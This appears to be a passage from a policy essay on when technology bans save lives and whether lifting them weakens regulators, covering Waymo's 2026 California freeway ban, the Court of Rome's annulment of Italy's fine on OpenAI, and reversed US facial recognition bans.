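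California's new rules came slowly. A law signed in 2024 lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but it took effect only in July 2026. In April 2025 the DMV proposed to collect more data from robotaxi companies and to allow itself milder penalties than suspension, such as limits on a fleet's size, speed or area. The DMV might want these options because suspending a permit, as it did with Cruise, stops all of a company's driverless cars, even though they may be dangerous only in some situations.

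### Waymo's two freeway stops in 2026

California's latest action against robotaxis was much narrower. According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 but let them continue on other streets. The company was then providing more than half a million passenger trips a week across its markets. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

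This was the second stop that year. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, and resumed the rides in late July. The DMV said the cars had again entered work zones despite "a prior restriction and corrective actions". The first safeguard had visibly failed after about three and a half months. A recall record could have confirmed that every car had the new software, but testing whether the software was good enough required driving near real or realistic roadworks.

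This time, the ban will last until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions", a DMV spokesperson said in ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo has continued to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, which should produce some of that evidence without putting driverless cars near road crews. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order covers only California, but Waymo also stopped commercial freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

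The effect on safety again depends on what replaces the rides. Crashes in roadwork zones kill nearly 900 people a year in the United States, and almost all of those crashes involve human drivers. Waymo's own researchers have found that its cars have about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets. If that advantage extends to freeways, passengers who switch to a human driver are less safe, even though road crews may be safer. A fair comparison would need to measure how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed work zones per million freeway miles. For passengers who stay with Waymo and take slower streets, the main effect is probably a longer trip.

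### When a stop is likely to save lives

Bans had the clearest benefits when the technology had a known fault, one company was responsible for it, an inspector could check the repair, and a safe substitute was available.

| Stop | Known fault | Who had to repair it | Who could check | Main substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's reactors, 2011–12 | Weak tsunami defences at some sites | Several power companies | A new regulator, with standards from 2013 | Fossil fuels, less heating and cooling |
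| Germany's reactors, 2011 | None that required immediate closure | Nobody, since closure was permanent | Nobody | Mainly coal |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Flight software | Boeing | FAA and foreign regulators | Other airliners |
| MAX 9, 2024 | Missing or loose bolts | Boeing and the airlines | Mechanics, using FAA instructions | Other airliners |
| Cruise, 2023 | Moving after a collision | Cruise | DMV, using Cruise's data | Human drivers, Waymo |
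| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Entering work zones | Waymo | DMV, using Waymo's evidence | Slower streets, human drivers |

Whatever replaces a banned technology affects safety from the first day, so misjudging the substitute does the most harm. A known fault and a capable inspector matter more as time passes, because they make it clear when the ban can end. Japan's reactors had a real weakness, but the standards for correcting it were issued more than two years after the accident, and people relied on the dangerous substitute throughout. Having one responsible company mostly saves time. Boeing could not wait for a competitor to act first, while a Japanese power company with a well-protected plant had to wait for rules written for the whole industry.

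A government can improve some of these conditions before an accident. It can train inspectors and give them direct access to a company's data, so that they do not have to rely on a video call. It can also decide which reactors or vehicles to stop first and how much replacement capacity that would take. The other conditions, such as whether the fault is as easy to find as four missing bolts, depend on the accident.

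## Whether lifting a ban weakens the regulator

When a regulator lifts a ban, other companies can see how the banned company got its product back on the market. If a vague promise was enough, the next company will probably offer one too. Lifting a ban so easily may therefore make the regulator's later warnings less effective, even if the product improved.

### When companies believe a threat

A company that receives a demand from a regulator can compare the cost of obeying with the expected penalty for refusing. The expected penalty is *p* × *q* × *F*, where *p* is the chance that the regulator carries out its threat, *q* is the chance that the penalty survives any court challenge, and *F* is the size of the penalty.

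Suppose a change to a chatbot costs €4 million and the threatened fine is €15 million. If the company puts both chances at 80 per cent, the expected fine is €9.6 million, so obeying is cheaper. If a judgment in another case then lowers *q* to 30 per cent, the expected fine drops to €3.6 million. Refusing is now cheaper, although the regulator is as determined as before.

The threat of a suspension depends much less on the courts, because the company loses money before a judge rules. Four weeks offline at €200,000 a day costs €5.6 million. With the same 80 per cent chance that the regulator acts, the expected loss is about €4.5 million, which exceeds the cost of the change. A regulator that loses a case about a fine can therefore still credibly threaten a suspension, unless companies can get a judge to lift it within days.

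The way a ban ends can lower either probability. If a regulator accepts assurances without testing them, as governments largely did with X's promises over Grok, companies may doubt that it will act again. If a court strikes down the penalty that followed the ban, other companies may expect to win their own appeals. And if each new government rewrites the rules, as happened with American research on dangerous pathogens, waiting for the next election can make more sense than complying.

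But keeping a ban in place can also hurt credibility. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat must come with an assurance, because people have little reason to obey if they expect the punishment anyway. A company that thinks its ban will continue whatever it does won't spend money on repairs. A regulator that restores a product once a repair has passed its tests shows the next company that repairs are worth making. The US Commerce Department tried to keep both the threat and the assurance when it ended its 18-day order on Fable 5 but reserved the right to reimpose it.

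### The fine that followed Italy's suspension

Italy's Garante kept investigating OpenAI after ChatGPT returned in April 2023, and in November 2024 it fined the company €15 million. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify the regulator of the data breach, trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, told people too little about how it used their data, and failed to check users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had not carried out the information campaign required as a condition for lifting the suspension.

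On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante no longer had authority to decide the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The objection concerned the "one-stop shop", a GDPR rule for companies that handle the data of people in several EU countries. If such a company has its main or only EU establishment in one country, that country's data protection authority takes the lead, and the others have to work through it. If the company has no EU establishment, every national authority can act against it separately. OpenAI went from having no EU establishment to having one while the Garante was still working on its case.

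| Date | Event | Who could fine OpenAI, on the court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | Data breach | Any national authority |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish subsidiary | Any national authority |
| 30 March 2023 | Garante suspends ChatGPT | Any national authority |
| 26 January 2024 | Garante opens penalty proceedings | Any national authority |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's regulator recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment | Normally Ireland alone |
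| 2 November 2024 | Garante imposes the fine | Normally Ireland alone |

The Garante had anticipated the problem. It kept the cases on breaches that had ended before February 2024 and sent Ireland the case on a breach that was still continuing, ChatGPT's false statements about people.

The judge, Damiana Colla, rejected this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of national authorities. The opinion is not binding, but courts treat it as an authoritative guide. According to the board, a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company establishes itself in the EU before a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion "mainly" concerned continuing breaches. Colla answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also thought the Garante had the questions in the wrong order, because a court would have to examine the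 nature of each breach before it knew which authority was allowed to examine it.

Other national authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland, which Colla took as further support for her reading. She made each side pay its own costs because the questions were new. OpenAI never paid the fine. The court had suspended it in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and the judgment cancelled the guarantee.

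The judgment did not annul the 2023 suspension, which it mentions only as background. Its reasoning even supports the suspension, because OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment in March 2023. In Colla's view, the Garante legitimately opened proceedings in January 2024 but was wrong to finish them itself. The trade publication PPC Land overstated the ruling when it wrote that the court had found Italy "had no right to judge OpenAI at all".

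### Who can still punish OpenAI

The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the alleged breaches, and writes in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) that the case file "merely changes hands".

Two data protection lawyers think Ireland may not have authority over the case either. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) point out that the court explained how Italy lost its authority but not how Ireland gained any over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. The clearest example is the unreported data breach, which OpenAI had 72 hours to report. As PPC Land notes, that deadline passed before the Irish subsidiary existed. If Christakis and Monga are right, no authority in Europe can now punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT.

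Christakis and Monga also worry that other companies could copy the sequence. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened an office in an EU country and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case would move to that country's regulator, which might be unable to punish violations that had already ended. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the point.

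This would weaken fines more than suspensions. The Court of Rome noted that Article 66 of the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another country has the lead. These measures can last up to three months. So the Garante could in principle suspend ChatGPT again if it showed real urgency, but it would normally have to leave any fine to Ireland. The judgment also doesn't help a company that stays out of the EU entirely.

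It is too early to tell whether companies will use the opening. OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the suspension, so it cannot have been trying to escape the penalty proceedings that followed. A company that wanted to copy the sequence would need a genuine establishment, and would then answer to a regulator that could fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue for later violations.

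### The prospect of an appeal

The Garante could appeal the judgment to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. No appeal had become public by early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends its timeline with the annulment, but the Garante could have filed an appeal without announcing it.

The Court of Cassation has sided with the Garante before after lower courts annulled its decisions. It did so twice in 2025, according to Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026). One case concerned a health authority's use of patient records and the other a local politician's social media posts, so neither is very informative about the one-stop shop.

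The Garante's wider record in the Court of Cassation is mixed. Il Sole 24 Ore (2026) reported that the court had rejected the Garante's appeal against a ruling that its twelve-month deadline for deciding a complaint was binding. In September, imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026) reported three judgments that it considered to have strengthened the authority's powers. A company trying to predict its own chances would learn little from the Garante's overall success rate and would have to look at the legal point in dispute.

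### The condition OpenAI did not meet

The annulment had another effect that received less attention. It removed the only penalty for breaking a condition of ChatGPT's return.

On 28 April 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the seven conditions due that month. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes what happened with the other two conditions.

On 31 May, OpenAI sent a list of options for age verification, including Italy's digital identity system and credit card checks. The Garante replied that the choice was the company's. On 29 September, a day before the final deadline, OpenAI wrote that it had chosen an outside firm, Yoti. Users could show an identity document or take a selfie, from which Yoti estimated their age with an average error of 1.79 years. An error of that size would let many twelve-year-olds pass as thirteen.

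The information campaign went badly. On 15 May OpenAI reported a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, notices in the print editions of two newspapers, a page on its own website and plans to make an educational video with the Garante. It had not agreed any of this with the regulator first, although the order required it to. Three days later the Garante objected strongly. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages, which the Garante considered unlikely to reach enough people. OpenAI argued in its defence that it had had little more than a month and few staff experienced in such campaigns, and that it had at most misunderstood the order.

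OpenAI reported full compliance with the conditions it faced while ChatGPT was offline, but failed one of the two that came due later. The bargaining argument predicts this, although the later conditions were also harder to meet. Unlike publishing a notice, running a national campaign requires broadcasters and an agreement with the regulator.

The Garante quickly checked whether OpenAI had run the required advertising campaign, but it had no suitable way to respond when OpenAI hadn't. Banning ChatGPT again for every Italian user over missing advertisements would have been hard to defend, and the fine took almost eighteen months. The people who lost most were those who had never used ChatGPT, whom the campaign was meant to reach. A regulator in this position would do better to require that important conditions be met before the product returns, or to attach a daily penalty to those that have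 to come later.

### Christakis's two verdicts

Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble and one of the two critics of the court's reasoning, had a mixed view of the Italian episode. Writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum the day after the annulment, he credited the 2023 suspension with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. He also thought that investigations across Europe had pushed OpenAI to open an EU office, appoint a data protection officer and publish a European privacy policy.

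He was scathing about formal enforcement. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had opened investigations in 2023, and an official from one EU country had told him that its decision on OpenAI was about to appear, but it never did. Italy's was the only final decision in Europe on the launch of a generative AI product, and it no longer stood.

Both assessments seem right. The suspension worked because OpenAI lost users immediately, while the fine could have an effect only if it was upheld in court.

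Luxembourg's regulator also lost such a case in the same month, when a court annulled its €746 million fine on Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. PPC Land cites an estimate that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. That figure may overstate the regulators' weakness, since Meta's pending appeal against a single €1.2 billion fine presumably accounts for much of it, and Meta could still lose.

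The annulment does not seem to have deterred the Garante from fining AI companies. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 for failings that included weak protection of minors, according to Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026). The company had been late in appointing an EU representative, which the GDPR requires only of companies with no establishment in the EU, so the one-stop shop probably did not stand in the Garante's way. The fine was about a hundredth of OpenAI's, and it is unclear whether the Garante had become more cautious or thought the case less serious.

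### Facial recognition bans that did not last

Lawmakers can drop a ban without a court's involvement, as they did with several American bans on police facial recognition in 2022 and 2023. Critics of such bans often cite these reversals as proof that the bans were a mistake. Comparing the rules that followed the bans with the rules that came before them helps show what the bans achieved.

| | Before the ban | During the ban | Afterwards |
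|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Police used the technology without public rules | No police use, from December 2020 | Searches for suspects in listed violent crimes, with reports to the council |
| Virginia | No state law on police use | From July 2021, local police needed a specific state law to use it | Listed uses only, with an accuracy standard and no live tracking |
| California (body cameras) | No state law | No facial recognition on the cameras or their footage, 2020 to 2022 | No state law |

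In New Orleans, a council that took office in January 2022 reversed the ban that July by 4 votes to 2. Killings had risen sharply, and the police and the mayor wanted the technology back. The new ordinance restricted its use far more than before the ban. Officers had to send a still image to trained examiners at a state centre and could not use the technology to track people in public.

The reporting rule also produced some evidence. Politico reported in 2023 that police had made 19 requests in nearly a year, and 15 went ahead. Nine of those searches found no match, and three of the other six returned a wrong one. Fifteen searches are too few to show how useful the technology is, but residents learned more about them than they had about searches before the ban.

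The stricter rules did not stop the police from using live alerts from Project NOLA's private cameras, and the Washington Post found in 2025 that the resulting arrests were missing from the department's reports to the council. That year, council members proposed loosening the rules further with an ordinance to legalize live use. The proposal had evidently not succeeded by 2026, when Stanley of the ACLU still described live use as a breach of city law. New Orleans may have damaged its credibility more by failing to enforce the 2022 ordinance than by repealing the ban.

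The 2022 law that replaced Virginia's ban allowed police to use facial recognition for a list of purposes, including identifying a suspect or a missing person. It barred police from using a match as grounds for a warrant and made it a crime for an officer to misuse the technology. It also set rules for the state police, whom the ban had not covered.

In federal tests, the software had to find the right person at least 98 per cent of the time when that person was in the database. This requirement does not measure how often the software returns an innocent person as a match when the culprit is not in the database, which may be how several of the known wrongful arrests began.

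In both places the replacement was weaker than the ban but stricter than what preceded it. One reason may be that the ban changed who needed a new law. Before the ban, people who wanted limits had to win a vote. Once it was in place, the police needed a vote to lift it, and accepting conditions was a way to win one. Strict rules can also come about without a ban, as they did in Detroit after a lawsuit.

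California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired on 1 January 2023 under a sunset clause, so no vote was needed to lift it. A later bill to restore the ban did not become law. Baltimore's ban on most private use of facial recognition lapsed at almost the same time because the city council did not extend it.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have halted enforcement of most state and local AI laws for ten years, possibly including some limits on facial recognition. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

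### Evidence on trust

The claim that lifting a ban damages a regulator's credibility is based mostly on argument rather than measurement. Measuring the damage would require comparing how companies or the public regarded the regulator before and after the ban was lifted, and separating the effect of lifting it from the effects of other events.

Good evidence supports part of the theory. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. After a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year, and most of the fall came from the other mills. Warnings and other steps without a financial penalty had no detectable effect. Companies evidently watch what happens to others, but the study covers their response when a regulator imposes a fine,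 and they may not react as strongly when a court removes one.

Company behaviour in the AI and facial recognition cases is harder to interpret. DeepSeek rejected the Garante's authority in January 2025, a month after the Garante announced its fine against OpenAI and more than a year before the court annulled that fine. The Garante's reputation for toughness was then about as high as it has ever been, so a loss of credibility can hardly explain DeepSeek's refusal.

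California's experience also suggests caution in drawing conclusions from a lifted ban. Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, decided in 2019 not to put facial recognition on them, before the state's ban began. It did not start a trial with police until December 2025, almost three years after the ban expired, and that trial was in Edmonton, Canada. The company's own policy and its worry about public reaction seem to have mattered more than the state law.

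The clearest loss of credibility among these cases came from a regulator acting late. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, the European aviation regulator carried out its own review and test flights instead of relying on the American FAA's judgment as usual, and it cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA did. The decision to lift the grounding did not cause this loss of confidence, and the public list of repairs gave European officials something to check.

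The Rome judgment could provide a better test because it helps companies that can move their cases to another country's regulator, but not those that stay outside the EU. A researcher could compare how quickly each group answers the Garante's requests and carries out its orders, before and after March 2026. If only the first group became slower, that would be evidence that the annulment had reduced the regulator's authority.
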